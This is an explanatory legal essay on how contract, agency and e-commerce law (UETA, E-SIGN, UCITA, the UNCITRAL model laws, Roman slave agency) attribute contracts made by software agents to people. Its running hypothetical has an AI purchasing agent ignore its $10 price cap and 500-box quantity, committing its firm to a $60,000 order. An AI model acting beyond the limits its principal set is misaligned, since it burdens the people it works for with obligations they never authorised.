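# How software agents acquire legal capacities through rules made for other purposes

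## What is a legal capacity, and what would it mean for software to have one?

Legal capacity is the ability to do a given kind of legally effective act in one's own name, such as making a contract, owning property or bringing a lawsuit. Adults have it, companies have most of it, and children have some of it. Lawyers ordinarily treat a computer program as property, but programs sell tickets, trade shares and accept orders, often without supervision, and these acts have legal consequences. Those consequences come from rules in contract law, agency law, company law and electronic commerce law. Legislators and judges made most of these rules to keep trade reliable, and gave little thought to the legal position of the software.

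That position matters more now that companies sell AI agents, meaning software that uses an AI model to choose its own steps toward a goal and acts on other systems. This is the engineering sense of "agent". In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, and whose authorised acts bind that principal. Whether an AI agent could ever be an agent in the legal sense is a separate and contested question.

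By late October 2026, an AI agent could fill a grocery cart and pay for it, according to *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), an article from the payments-industry news site PYMNTS, although each retailer decides whether to let the agent in. Amazon keeps outside agents off its site, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reported. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a survey by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US policy organisation, covers Amazon's own "Buy For Me" feature, which sends customers' payment and address details to other merchants and buys from them. The survey also found that many providers still ask the user to confirm a purchase or cap its size.

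Suppose a firm drops the confirmation step. It tells its AI agent to keep 500 boxes of paper in stock and to pay no more than $10 a box. The agent accepts 5,000 boxes at $12 each from a supplier's pricing program, which also runs unattended. The supplier now expects $60,000, though filling an empty storeroom under the firm's instructions would have cost at most $5,000. Nobody at either company knew of the order when the programs made it. Is there a contract? If so, who has to pay, and can the firm get out of it?

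### Persons, capacities and powers

A legal person is an entity that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Legal persons have never corresponded closely to human beings. Chopra and White point out in *Artificial Agents* that English admiralty law lets a claimant sue a ship, and that before the mid-nineteenth century English law gave a married woman, for most purposes, no legal personality apart from her husband's.

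The phrase "legal capacity" has more than one meaning, as Kurki (2023) explains in *Legal Personhood*. In the civil-law countries of continental Europe, it traditionally means the ability to hold rights, so a newborn baby has it. Disability lawyers use the same phrase for the power to make one's own decisions, which a baby lacks. The narrower sense given at the start avoids this ambiguity by attaching capacity to one kind of act at a time. A baby who owns a house, for example, lacks the capacity to sell it herself.

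A legal power is the ability to change legal relations, one's own or another person's, by an act. An employee who orders stock on the firm's account puts the firm in debt but owes nothing herself. She may even have the power to do something she isn't permitted to do. If she ignores a spending limit that the seller had no reason to know about, the firm may still have to pay. A person can also have a power over someone else's affairs without having full capacity in their own. Chopra and White note that in Anglo-American law, children who cannot contract for themselves can contract on behalf of adults.

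On the traditional account, which Kurki calls the Orthodox View, something may qualify as a legal person by holding a single right or duty, or even by being able to hold one. Kurki objects that this account includes too much. Slaves in the American South could appeal against criminal convictions, and welfare laws today protect animals in ways that many theorists count as rights, yet lawyers class both slaves and animals as non-persons.

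Under Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, personhood is a cluster of separable "incidents". Passive incidents require nothing of the holder. They include protection of life and bodily integrity, the ability to own property, immunity from being someone else's property, and standing in court. Active incidents are chiefly the ability to make contracts and legal decisions without a representative, and responsibility for one's own wrongs. An infant has only the passive incidents, while a sane adult has both kinds. No single incident is essential, though the standard cases, humans and companies, hold nearly all of them.

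Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, likewise describe personality as a category that groups together bundles of rights and obligations. In legal reasoning, it links certain facts to a set of legal effects. They add that this doesn't explain why the law ties these particular effects together, and they look for the answer in the social purposes behind the rules. The bundles differ from case to case. For example, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor observe in *AI as Legal Persons* that a company can contract and sue but cannot be a spouse.

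Kurki concedes that the older account is simpler than the bundle view and draws a clearer boundary around legal personhood. For software, though, the bundle view's less definite boundary is useful because it lets us consider one capacity at a time. It also keeps a loosely chosen word in a statute from settling whether software is a legal person. Virginia gives delivery robots on its sidewalks "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Under the Orthodox View, a literal reading of that sentence makes the robots legal persons. Kurki reads it as shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules to robots, and notes that the same statute also mentions rights for bicycles. A driver who crushed one of the robots would presumably compensate its owner rather than the robot.

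### Four rules that are easy to confuse

People who say that "the law lets AI make contracts" may have any of four rules in mind, and the legal outcome of the $60,000 order is different under each.

The most modest rule is a validity rule, which stops the firm from getting out of the contract merely because no human reviewed the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model for US state law, contains such a rule. A validity rule does not by itself identify the parties, and a party can still object to the contract on other grounds, such as mistake.

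Attribution supplies the missing party by counting an act performed by software as the act of a particular person. Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) gives the example of investment banks whose programs trade at superhuman speed. Every trade is in the bank's name, the program has no funds of its own, and the bank is liable for whatever the program agrees to. On this approach the program is a tool, like a pen, so the firm owes the supplier $60,000, and the $10 limit concerns only the firm and whoever sold it the software.

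If the law treated the AI agent as the firm's agent in the legal sense, the limit would matter, because a court would ask what the firm had authorised and what it had led the supplier to believe. An order for ten times the quantity at a fifth over the price might then fall outside the agent's authority, and the firm could refuse it. The supplier would have no contract claim against anyone else. According to Chopra and White, it could not sue the software, which would still not be a person, but it might have a product-liability claim against the designer.

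The supplier could sue the AI agent itself for exceeding its authority only if the agent had legal capacity in its own name. The value of that claim would depend on what the agent owned, and Chopra and White admit that it is unclear where its assets would come from. They conclude that the difficulties of electronic contracting do not justify making software a legal person, since the other approaches work well enough.

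Validity and attribution require so little of software that a vending machine would satisfy them. Agency requires something that can act between two parties and exercise an authority, and capacity requires a separate holder of rights and debts. A legal system can therefore adopt rules on validity and attribution without moving toward agency or capacity for software. Evidence that software "can form contracts" is usually evidence of validity and attribution alone.

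### The Roman slave

Roman law separated the power to bind another person from the capacity to hold rights oneself, and much of Roman commerce relied on that separation. In Scott's 1932 translation of *The Digest or Pandects*, the emperor Justinian's compilation of Roman legal writing, the jurist Ulpian states that a slave can neither owe anything nor be owed anything. Slaves nevertheless managed shops, workshops and banks, and the people who dealt with them could sue the master.

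The description of slaves as non-persons is modern. Kurki points out that the Roman jurist Gaius discussed slaves under the law of persons as well as the law of things. Much later scholars drew the strict division between the two. But a slave clearly could not contract, own property or sue on his own account.

How much the master owed depended on how he had set the slave to work. According to Zwalve's *Callistus' Case* (2002), he owed the full price if he had ordered the particular deal. He also owed in full if he had put the slave in charge of a business and the contract belonged to that business. Ulpian explains that the praetor, the magistrate who created this claim, thought people who benefit from a manager's acts should also answer for the manager's contracts. The appointment limited which contracts bound the master, so a manager appointed to buy did not bind him by selling. According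 to Scott's text, it also made little difference whether the manager was a slave or free.

A slave could also manage a *peculium*, a fund held with the master's permission and kept apart from the master's accounts. It could include land, debts owed by outsiders, and other slaves. A creditor who had relied only on the fund could recover no more than its value, after the master had deducted whatever the slave "owed" him. If the fund held 100 gold coins, the slave "owed" his master 40, and a supplier claimed 80, the supplier got at most 60. In AD 222 a man named Callistus asked the emperor whether he could recover more than this from a slave's owner. As Zwalve reports it, the emperor answered that he could if the master's own estate had profited from the deal, or if the slave had been running a business for the master and had made the contract as part of that business.

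Zwalve compares the arrangement to a modern limited company and thinks Roman law had in effect created a new, fictitious person, the fund itself. Kurki sees the arrangement as an extension of the owner's legal personality, because the owner could end it whenever he liked. The *Digest* supports Kurki on this point. It expressly states that the master can increase the fund, reduce it or take all of it away, which he could not do if the fund held property in its own right.

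Two Roman problems closely resemble the paper order. One is how outsiders learn the limits of an agent's authority. A master could post a notice forbidding contracts with his slave, but in Scott's translation, Ulpian required it to be in plain letters legible from the ground, in a conspicuous place, and in a language suited to the locality. Even a proper notice protected him only in part. A shop sign forbidding business with the slave Januarius freed the master from full liability for the shop, but creditors could still claim against the fund. Some of the payment protocols that the Future of Privacy Forum describes serve the same purpose as the shop sign by showing a merchant what an AI agent has authority to buy.

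The other problem is that a subordinate may exceed his instructions. A master had appointed a slave to lend money on security. The slave also made other financial deals, ran up debts, and fled with the cash. The emperor's legal advisers thought the master owed nothing on the unauthorised contracts, but the emperor held him liable for all of them. Zwalve attributes the decision to the master having let the practice go on for a considerable time. By the same reasoning, a firm that let its buying software overspend for months without complaint could be liable for the unauthorised purchases.

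Chopra and White use the slave to answer the objection that software cannot bind a principal because it is not a person. The example shows that a legal system can give this power to something that is not a legal person, but not that any modern system has given it to software. Unlike software, the slave was a human being, and the law partly recognised his purposes. He could buy his freedom out of the fund, and Zwalve records that he could complain to a magistrate if the master took the money and refused to free him. So he had at least one enforceable claim of his own, whereas the paper-buying agent has none.

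### How to test for a capacity

Four questions distinguish these cases: whether the act changes anyone's legal relations, whose relations it changes, who can undo the change, and whether the one who acted can own property, owe money, sue, or be sued. The last two correspond to two scales that Kurki uses for AI systems, which measure how far others can cancel what the system does and how far its assets are separate from its owner's. The scales are independent. For example, a teenager's savings can belong entirely to her even though a parent can still control how she spends them.

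| Who or what acts | Does the act change legal relations? | Whose? | Who can undo it? | Own, owe, sue or face suit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's trading program | Yes | The bank's | Not the bank, merely because the program acted alone | No |
| Roman slave with a fund | Yes | The master's, usually up to the value of the fund | The master could withdraw the fund or forbid future dealings | No, apart from narrow exceptions such as the claim to promised freedom |
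| Teenager with savings | Yes, within limits | Her own | A guardian, in some cases | Yes, with a guardian's help in court |
| Adult | Yes | Her own | Nobody, as a rule | Yes |

The question about owning and owing is easy to answer for the AI agent that bought the paper. The agent may hold the password to a bank account, but the money in the account belongs to the firm. Whether the firm can undo the order is harder to answer, because it depends on whether we apply attribution or agency.

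The same result can also come about deliberately or incidentally. A legal development is deliberate when the lawmaker decided the question of status, for or against, as New Zealand did when it passed an act treating the Whanganui River as a legal person. A development is incidental when the lawmaker made the rule for another purpose and the effect on the non-person followed from it. The praetor's edict on business managers was incidental, since its stated reason was fairness between masters and the people who dealt with their managers. Virginia's robot law is also incidental, if Kurki reads it correctly, as are statutes that uphold automated contracts to make online trade dependable.

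The distinction matters in practice because a lawmaker who decides to create a new legal person has a reason to settle at the same time what assets stand behind it, who speaks for it in court and who can end it. When a capacity arises as a by-product of other rules, nobody has to settle those matters. Roman jurists worked them out one dispute at a time, down to details such as the lettering on a shop sign. Scholars disagree about whether modern rules on automated trade are together creating an unplanned capacity of this kind.

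## How did US statutes come to let programs form contracts without human review?

A contract requires agreement, which American lawyers call mutual assent. Courts judge assent by what each side's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, and they ignore private reservations. Even this undemanding test is hard to apply to the paper order, in which a firm's AI agent ordered 5,000 boxes at $12 each from a supplier's pricing program. Nobody at either company said or did anything about that quantity or price. If a contract requires a human's assent to the particular deal, the two companies have no contract.

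### Machines in court before the statutes

Courts first faced a simpler version of the problem with automatic machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in December 1970, a driver took a ticket from a machine at the entrance to a car park. The ticket referred to conditions posted inside, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries. The driver was seriously injured when he came back for his car. Lord Denning reasoned that the company had made a standing offer to anyone who drove up, and that the driver had accepted it by doing so. The contract was complete before the ticket came out, so the company could not add conditions afterwards.

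On this analysis, the company assented when it installed the machine, so nobody had to be on duty when a customer arrived. That reasoning works well for a machine that offers everyone the same deal, but less well for a program that sets its own prices and quantities, because nobody chose those terms in advance.

In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer reinstated a lapsed car policy after an accident, with coverage starting before the accident. The insurer blamed the computer and objected to paying. A US federal appeals court held the insurer to the policy, reasoning that a computer acts only on the information and directions that people supply, so the error was the company's own.

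Neither case involved a machine on both sides. By the 1990s, manufacturers' computers were ordering parts directly from suppliers' computers. Large trading partners could first sign a master agreement to treat such orders as valid. Strangers dealing over the web usually had no such agreement and could only hope that a court would extend the older cases to them.

### A statute about paperwork

The main American model for these statutes is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, or UETA, which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission, approved in July 1999. The Conference's members are lawyers, judges and law professors whom the states appoint to draft model statutes, which each state's legislature can then choose to enact. The official text, *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)*, includes comments explaining each section.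 These comments are the best evidence of what the drafters meant, though they are not law.

The drafters mainly wanted to remove legal requirements for paper. They cite a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston that found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep cancelled checks. Their central rule, in section 7, is that nobody may deny legal effect to a record, signature or contract solely because it is electronic. In the prefatory note, they describe the Act as "minimalist and procedural" and write that it is "NOT a general contracting statute".

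Henry Gabriel, a law professor who sat on the drafting committee, gives the same account in *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000). He writes that the Act has only 21 sections largely because the drafters chose to keep out of substantive law. They modelled much of it on an earlier UNCITRAL text and found very few places where the existing rules on evidence, proof and contract formation were inadequate for electronic trade. Contracts made by unattended programs were one of the few subjects they wrote a special rule for.

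### Whose act is it?

Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records or performances", without review or action by an individual. An "automated transaction" is one in which at least one party's acts or records are not reviewed by an individual in the ordinary course. The comments give the example of a customer ordering books from a website. The transaction is automated because the bookseller's machine takes the order, even though a person placed it. When a carmaker's computer orders parts from a supplier's computer, both sides are automated.

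Many of today's shopping agents ask the user to confirm a purchase, but under this definition the purchase is still an automated transaction if nobody at the shop looks at it.

The Act's definitions of "transaction" and "person" limit how these terms apply to software. A transaction takes place between "two or more persons". A person is an individual, a corporation, a partnership, a government agency or one of several other bodies, ending with "any other legal or commercial entity". Software isn't listed, and a program could fall under the closing phrase only if some other law had already made it an entity. The comments call an electronic agent a machine and "a tool". Two programs that traded on no person's behalf would not be carrying out a transaction under the Act.

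Section 14 follows the same pattern. It allows the interaction of "electronic agents of the parties" to form a contract, even if no individual knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. The parties are the people or companies that use the programs. A second paragraph covers dealings between a program and an individual, such as when someone clicks "I agree" on a website. A third leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law.

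The drafters address the remaining problem, assent, in a single sentence of the comments: "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine." The carmaker therefore forms its intention when it sets up the ordering system and switches it on. This resembles Lord Denning's reasoning about the car park, except that the company no longer has to fix the terms beforehand and only has to intend that the program make deals.

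Section 9 is the attribution rule. It makes an electronic record or signature attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". Read alone, this is close to circular, so the comment does most of the work. A person's acts include those of human agents and those of an electronic agent, "i.e., the tool, of the person". The drafters give three examples of a purchase order that belongs to the buyer:

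- The buyer types their own name on an emailed order.
- An employee with authority types the buyer's name.
- The buyer's computer, programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory information, issues an order bearing the buyer's name.

In its comment, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws admits that the rule "may appear to state the obvious". It explains that the rule ensures that a record or signature is ascribed to "the person operating or programing the machine" and not to the machine. The Conference had considered that the act might legally count as the machine's own, and it wrote the provision to exclude that possibility.

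Gabriel calls section 9 a modest rule. It covers only whether a person's acts were causally connected to the record, regardless of what the person intended. Under section 9(b), the effect of an attributed record depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law. A firm can therefore accept that an order came from its system and still argue that the order doesn't bind it.

Signatures work in the same way. An electronic signature is a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. Signatures matter for the paper order because US sales law generally requires a signed writing to enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more. When the AI agent puts the firm's name on the order, the signature is the firm's, and the intent to sign comes from the firm having set up the system.

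### Software that does more than follow instructions

In the comments, the drafters justify holding the user responsible by saying that a tool "has no independent volition of its own". But they also wrote that within the useful life of the Act, electronic agents might be able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". Artificial intelligence might let a computer learn from experience, change the instructions in its own programs and devise new ones. If that happened, they wrote, courts could interpret the term "electronic agent" to take these new abilities into account.

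The drafters took their description of such a computer from "Can Computers Make Contracts?", a 1996 article by Tom Allen and Robin Widdison in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. The article discussed several ways for the law to respond, including treating some computers as legal persons. The drafters quoted it only on what computers might become able to do.

The drafters' invitation to the courts is best read cautiously, as letting a court include learning software in the definition of "electronic agent" so that people can't escape their contracts by pointing out that the program was more advanced than those of 1999. A bolder court could read it as permission to treat an autonomous program as more than a tool, perhaps with intentions of its own, but the cautious reading fits the Act much better. The invitation concerns one definition, and stretching it would not change the definitions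 of "person" and "transaction". Section 14 would still refer to the electronic agents "of the parties". Under the comment to section 6, courts are also to apply the Act to unforeseen technologies, but for the stated purpose of validating new media. It would be strange if drafters who disclaimed any change to substantive contract law had created a new kind of contracting party in a comment.

But if the user is responsible because the tool has no volition, it isn't obvious why the user should stay responsible once the tool has some. Proskauer, a US law firm, raises this point in its analysis of how these statutes apply to AI agents, along with another about the phrase "programing and use". The carmaker of 1999 chose the stock levels and order sizes, so the programming and the use reflected the same wishes. With an AI agent, one company builds the software and a customer gives it instructions.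 The developer might design the agent to buy from merchants it has commercial deals with, even when they are poor value for the customer.

The prefatory note suggests that the customer's intention counts, since it refers to machines "programmed and used by people" and says that the machines' actions bind "the user of the machine". The comment to section 9 is looser, because it mentions the person operating *or* programming the machine. Proskauer doubts that a modest conflict of interest between user and developer would shift liability to the developer, but expects harder questions if their wishes differ greatly. The customer might also have a claim against the developer under the terms of service or consumer law, but that would be a separate dispute, and the seller could still seek payment from the customer.

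While the US and Canadian drafts were still in progress, Ian Kerr's *Spirits in the Material World* proposed an approach based on the law of agency. That approach would make the program's authority the central issue, whereas under the UETA comments, the only question is whether the program was the user's tool.

### Congress and a stronger model law

Congress passed its own statute, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), in June 2000, with the House approving the final version 426 to 4. The debate was about trade. In the Congressional Record's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000), Senator Conrad Burns of Montana predicted that electronic commerce would grow from $500 billion to about $1.6 trillion by 2003, and praised the bill for sparing consumers needless exchanges of paper.

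Section 101(h) of E-SIGN, which covers unattended programs, bars anyone from denying legal effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in forming, creating or delivering it. This protection applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person whom the contract would bind. The first half of the subsection is purely a validity rule. Without the attribution condition, it might seem to give federal support to orders that a fraudster's program placed in a stranger's name.

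Congress didn't define "legally attributable". The same part of the U.S. Code (2011) preserves people's existing legal rights and obligations, except for requirements that contracts or other records be written, signed or on paper, so whether a program's action is attributable to someone must depend mostly on state law. E-SIGN's definition of "person", in the text on GovInfo, the federal document site, begins with the same list of individuals, corporations and other bodies as UETA's, so it provides no stronger basis than UETA's for treating software as the person bound.

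The record of the debate does little to explain the attribution condition. The committee that settled the final wording issued no official explanation, so Senator Spencer Abraham, the bill's main author, supplied one himself. He explained the rules on consumers' consent to electronic documents in great detail but gave section 101(h) only one sentence, which did not mention the condition.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, or UCITA, went further than either statute. The Conference approved it in the same year as UETA, mainly for software licences and online information. Under section 107, a person who selects an electronic agent to make agreements "is bound by the operations of the electronic agent", whether or not anyone reviewed them. Other provisions describe the program itself as manifesting assent, provided it has had an opportunity to review the terms. This requires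 the terms to appear in a form to which "a reasonably configured electronic agent" could react.

This is the closest any of the three texts comes to treating software as a participant that can read terms and agree to them, but the person who selected the program is still the one bound. UCITA also expressly allows courts to grant relief when the programs' operations result from fraud or electronic mistake.

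| Statute | Rule on contracts made by programs | Link between program and person | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA (1999) | Interacting programs may form a contract without human awareness | The act of a person's tool is the person's act | Business, commercial and governmental transactions, with exceptions |
| UCITA (1999) | Programs can manifest assent and form contracts | Whoever selects the program is bound by its operations | Software and other computer information |
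| E-SIGN (2000) | Use of a program is not in itself a ground for denying legal effect | The program's act must be "legally attributable" to the person bound | Interstate and foreign commerce, with exceptions |

UCITA failed largely because consumer groups, libraries and others thought it favoured software companies over their customers. Its rules on electronic agents had little to do with the failure. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it, and several states passed laws to protect their residents from it. The strongest American rule on contracts made by programs is therefore law in only two states and covers only a limited class of transactions.

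### Adoption, court decisions and plans for reform

UETA spread quickly. Gabriel counted 23 adopting states by December 2000, and Proskauer now counts 49 and the District of Columbia. Some legislatures kept the model wording almost intact, as Ohio did in its version of section 14, which the legal database Trellis lists as *Section 1306.13 Automated transaction contracts terms*. E-SIGN, the federal statute, encourages this by letting a state that enacts UETA's official text replace E-SIGN's general rules with its own.

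New York is the exception. Its Electronic Signatures and Records Act gives electronic records the same force as paper ones but doesn't mention electronic agents. E-SIGN requires that electronic contracts have the same legal effect as paper ones, and a New York appellate court has treated that requirement as part of the state's law. Proskauer suggests that E-SIGN's provision on electronic agents could fill the gap in the same way, but acknowledges that the law is less settled in New York than elsewhere.

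Few court decisions address contracts made by unattended programs, and the best-known ones did not depend on section 14. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company's software repeatedly queried a database of website owners. Each reply came with terms restricting the use of the data for marketing. A federal appeals court held the company to those terms because people at the company knew about them and the company kept taking the data.

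*Internet Archive v. Shell* (2007) came closer to the difficult question of whether a program can commit an organization to terms that none of its staff have read. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, had used an automated crawler to copy a site with a notice that anyone who copied it entered into a contract with its owner. A federal court in Colorado dismissed several of the owner's claims but let the contract claim continue. The parties then settled, so the court never decided that question.

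More disputes seem likely. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* introduces a paper by Bridget McCormack, who heads that arbitration organisation, and the law professor David Hoffman. The paper's title ends with the warning "The Courts Are Coming". Stanford Law School's research project *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* is more optimistic about the existing statutes. One of its working hypotheses is that UETA and E-SIGN can "easily be leveraged" to deal with many of the problems AI agents create.

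The Uniform Law Commission had shown no public sign of reopening the subject by mid-2026. In April, its *Study Committees* page listed 20 committees, including one on state governments' use of AI but none on AI agents or electronic contracting. The seven committees in its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) deal with subjects such as deed fraud and the ownership of pets after divorce. At its July meeting, the Commission approved four acts, on subjects such as trusts and child welfare, and debated three more, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026). None concerned AI agents. For now, any change to the law will have to come from courts or individual legislatures.

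### The paper order under UETA

Suppose the firm and its supplier are both in a state that has enacted UETA. The Act applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, but their conduct can show such an agreement, and here each company has put a program online to trade. Section 14 then rules out the firm's simplest defence, that no human knew about the order.

Attribution is nearly as clear. The order came from the firm's own system and carried its name, as in the third example under section 9. But the computer in that example does what its owner programmed it to do, whereas the paper agent bought ten times the intended quantity at a price above its limit. If section 9 is a test of causation, as Gabriel describes it, the firm can't successfully argue that the order wasn't its act, because it set the agent to work and the order resulted. The case would be different if a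 hacker had taken over the agent, and the comments expressly allow evidence of that kind.

Section 10(2) of the Act lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return or destroy anything received as instructed, and not have benefited from what was received. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a bookseller's website could use this provision if the site had no confirmation screen. The bookseller cannot remove this right by contract, so it has a reason to add the screen.

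None of this helps the firm, because nobody there typed anything wrong and the error was made by the firm's own program. The drafters considered this situation and wrote in the comment that section 10(2) "applies only to errors made by individuals". They called an error by the electronic agent a "system error", to which other rules apply.

The Future of Privacy Forum reads the provision more broadly, as letting people avoid purchases by their shopping agents if they had no chance to correct an error. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text or the comment. A shopper whose own AI agent buys the wrong shoes has made no error in dealing with someone else's program. The provision could still apply if the assistant belongs to the shop and the shopper gives it a mistaken instruction. Some consumer cases may therefore depend on whether a tool supplied by a third company counts as the user's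 electronic agent or that company's, and the Act has no test for deciding which it is.

Section 10(1) gives the firm a narrower chance to avoid the order. The firm could do so if the two companies had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a call to confirm any order above 1,000 boxes, only the supplier had failed to follow it, and the call would have revealed the error. Without such an agreement, the parties' contract and the general law of mistake govern the dispute under section 10(3).

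Under that law, a party that alone made a mistake usually has to show that it didn't bear the risk of the mistake. It also needs a further ground, such as that the other side had reason to know of the mistake. A price of $12 wouldn't alert a supplier, but an order for 5,000 boxes might if the firm had never bought more than 500. The supplier would argue that the firm bore the risk because it chose to remove the confirmation step and could have put a hard limit on the agent's spending. The firm's error also looks more like a bad prediction about how its software would behave than a mistake about existing facts, and courts are less willing to excuse bad predictions.

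The firm could argue instead that the order was outside the AI agent's authority, as it might if a human buyer had ignored instructions. The drafters described the program as a tool, which counts against this argument because a tool has no authority to exceed. But section 3 leaves every transaction subject to "other applicable substantive law", so UETA does not prevent a court from hearing the argument.

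## How do the UNCITRAL texts treat contracts made by automated systems?

UETA is a model for US states, so it may not govern the paper order if the supplier is in Singapore. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL, tries to bring national laws on international sales into line. Delegates from its member states negotiate conventions, which bind the countries that join them, and model laws, which a legislature can copy, adapt or ignore. UNCITRAL has written rules on contracts made by computers three times, in 1996, 2005 and 2024. None of these texts lets a computer be a party to a contract. They differ mainly in how they identify the person responsible for the computer's actions and how far they protect someone whose system acts unexpectedly.

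### From programmed computers to websites

The Model Law on Electronic Commerce dates from 1996, when large companies' computers sent each other orders in an agreed format. Article 13 attributes a message to the "originator", meaning the sender, if it came from someone with authority to act for the originator or from a system "programmed by, or on behalf of, the originator to operate automatically". The guide to the 1996 text warned against reading it as making a computer the subject of rights and obligations.

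This test suits a buyer that had its own ordering system built, but it suits the paper agent less well because a developer programmed that agent for sale to many customers and the firm only gave it instructions.

Other parts of article 13 go beyond identifying the sender. A recipient can sometimes hold the apparent sender to a message that an unauthorised person sent. But a recipient who should have known that a transmission error had altered a message cannot rely on it. In a secretariat note on consolidating its texts, UNCITRAL (2026) reports that legislatures have not widely enacted the paragraphs containing these rules (3 to 6). It suggests this is because the rules divide risk between the parties and so intrude on ordinary contract law.

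The 2005 Electronic Communications Convention covers contracts between parties in different countries, but not consumer purchases. Under article 12, a contract made by a program is not invalid or unenforceable merely because no human being checked the program's individual actions or the resulting contract. Like section 14 of UETA, the article applies whether the program deals with a human being or with another program. Article 12 deals only with validity, and no other article attributes a program's acts to anyone, though the Convention's explanatory note points to the person on whose behalf the program operates.

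Article 14 of the Convention helps people who make typing errors, much as section 10(2) of UETA does. If a supplier's website gives the buyer no chance to correct an error, the buyer can withdraw the mistaken part of the message, provided the buyer notifies the supplier as soon as possible and has had no material benefit from the goods. Here too the error must be a human's, so the paper firm cannot use the article.

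### What counts as an automated system

In 2018 the Czech government proposed that UNCITRAL's secretariat follow legal developments in smart contracts and AI, and a working group took up the subject in 2022. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022) describes how delegates considered an imaginary "smart warehouse" whose owner licensed software from other companies to forecast stock and order from suppliers. The paper firm is in almost exactly the same position as that owner.

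The Commission adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting by consensus in July 2024. That December, the UN General Assembly recommended the text to all states in a resolution passed without a vote, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). UNCITRAL (2025) then published the ten articles with a guide to each.

Article 1 of the Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". One proposal was to drop the word "necessary", in case it excluded systems that other laws place under human oversight. UNCITRAL's *Report of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law* (2024) records the reply that the working group had added the word precisely to include those systems. The Model Law can therefore still cover orders placed by an AI agent when a firm supervises it.

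Article 1(2) adds that a system may operate in a "deterministic or non-deterministic manner". A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, as a vending machine should. An AI agent may place different orders given the same instructions and facts. UETA leaves the courts to decide how its definition applies to learning software, whereas article 1(2) expressly covers such software.

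The drafters also rejected the word "autonomous" and wrote of a system's "actions" rather than its "decisions", because "autonomous" and "decisions" might imply an independent will. During the 2022 session, someone pointed out that article 12 of the Convention refers only to review by natural persons, so a check by another program would not count. The reply was that "person" presupposed the capacity to contract, which machines did not have.

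In the guide, UNCITRAL describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". This is a deliberate statement about legal status in a project meant mainly to make trade reliable. But it appears only in the guide, which a country does not enact when it enacts the ten articles. The articles do not ban legal personality for software. They attribute its actions to a "person" and give no sign that the system could be that person.

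### How a "sole ground" rule works

Article 5(1) protects a contract from challenge "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in forming it. Article 5(3) gives the same protection to individual actions, such as an offer or an insurer's rejection of a claim.

The word "sole" confines the rule to one argument. Suppose the paper firm raises three objections to the order:

- No human being looked at it.
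- The companies' existing agreement requires a manager to approve any order above $20,000.
- The supplier should have seen that the quantity was a mistake.

Article 5 rules out only the objection that no person reviewed the contract. The firm can still rely on the approval clause, because that objection rests on the agreement itself, and UNCITRAL confirms in the guide that such contractual requirements remain effective. National law on mistake determines whether the firm can escape the contract because of the quantity.

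In 2022 the working group considered a suggestion to state the principle positively. It kept the negative form because, according to UNCITRAL, a positive rule would have validated automated contracts that were invalid for other reasons. For example, a rule that automated contracts are valid might have validated one that a party obtained by fraud.

Delegates disagreed about extending the protection to contracts that people make but software performs. Such contracts raised doubts in some legal systems but not in others, and delegates feared that a special rule would suggest there was a problem. The extension, in Article 5(2), is therefore optional. Article 6 uses the same "sole ground" wording to protect contracts written in computer code and terms that depend on changing data, such as a market price.

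Article 5 leaves legislatures free to require human review wherever they want it. Suppose a statute makes a loan void unless a person has checked the application. The lender could argue that article 5 forbids denying validity on that ground. But under article 2(2), the Model Law does not affect any rule on the "design, commissioning, operation or use of automated systems", so the statute prevails. Article 5 removes doubts that arise from general contract law, such as whether a machine's output can express a party's will.

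Article 9 likewise preserves laws that require disclosure. Delegates considered adding a disclosure duty but left the matter to consumer, privacy and AI legislation. The information they had in mind included who had deployed the system, records of how it operated, and notice to people that they were dealing with a machine.

Article 10 uses the sole-ground technique to prevent users from avoiding liability. A company that breaks a data-protection rule or fails to perform a contract cannot escape the consequences solely because its software caused the breach.

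### Finding the person who used the system

Article 7 sets the rule for attributing an automated system's actions. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, in their own contract or by accepting a platform's rules, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise, an action is attributed "to the person who uses the system for that purpose".

A court could use the 1996 rule to choose between possible human senders, such as an employee and an impostor. UNCITRAL explains that Article 7 links the output to a person "to the exclusion of the system itself". The UETA comment on section 9 also rules out attributing the output to the system.

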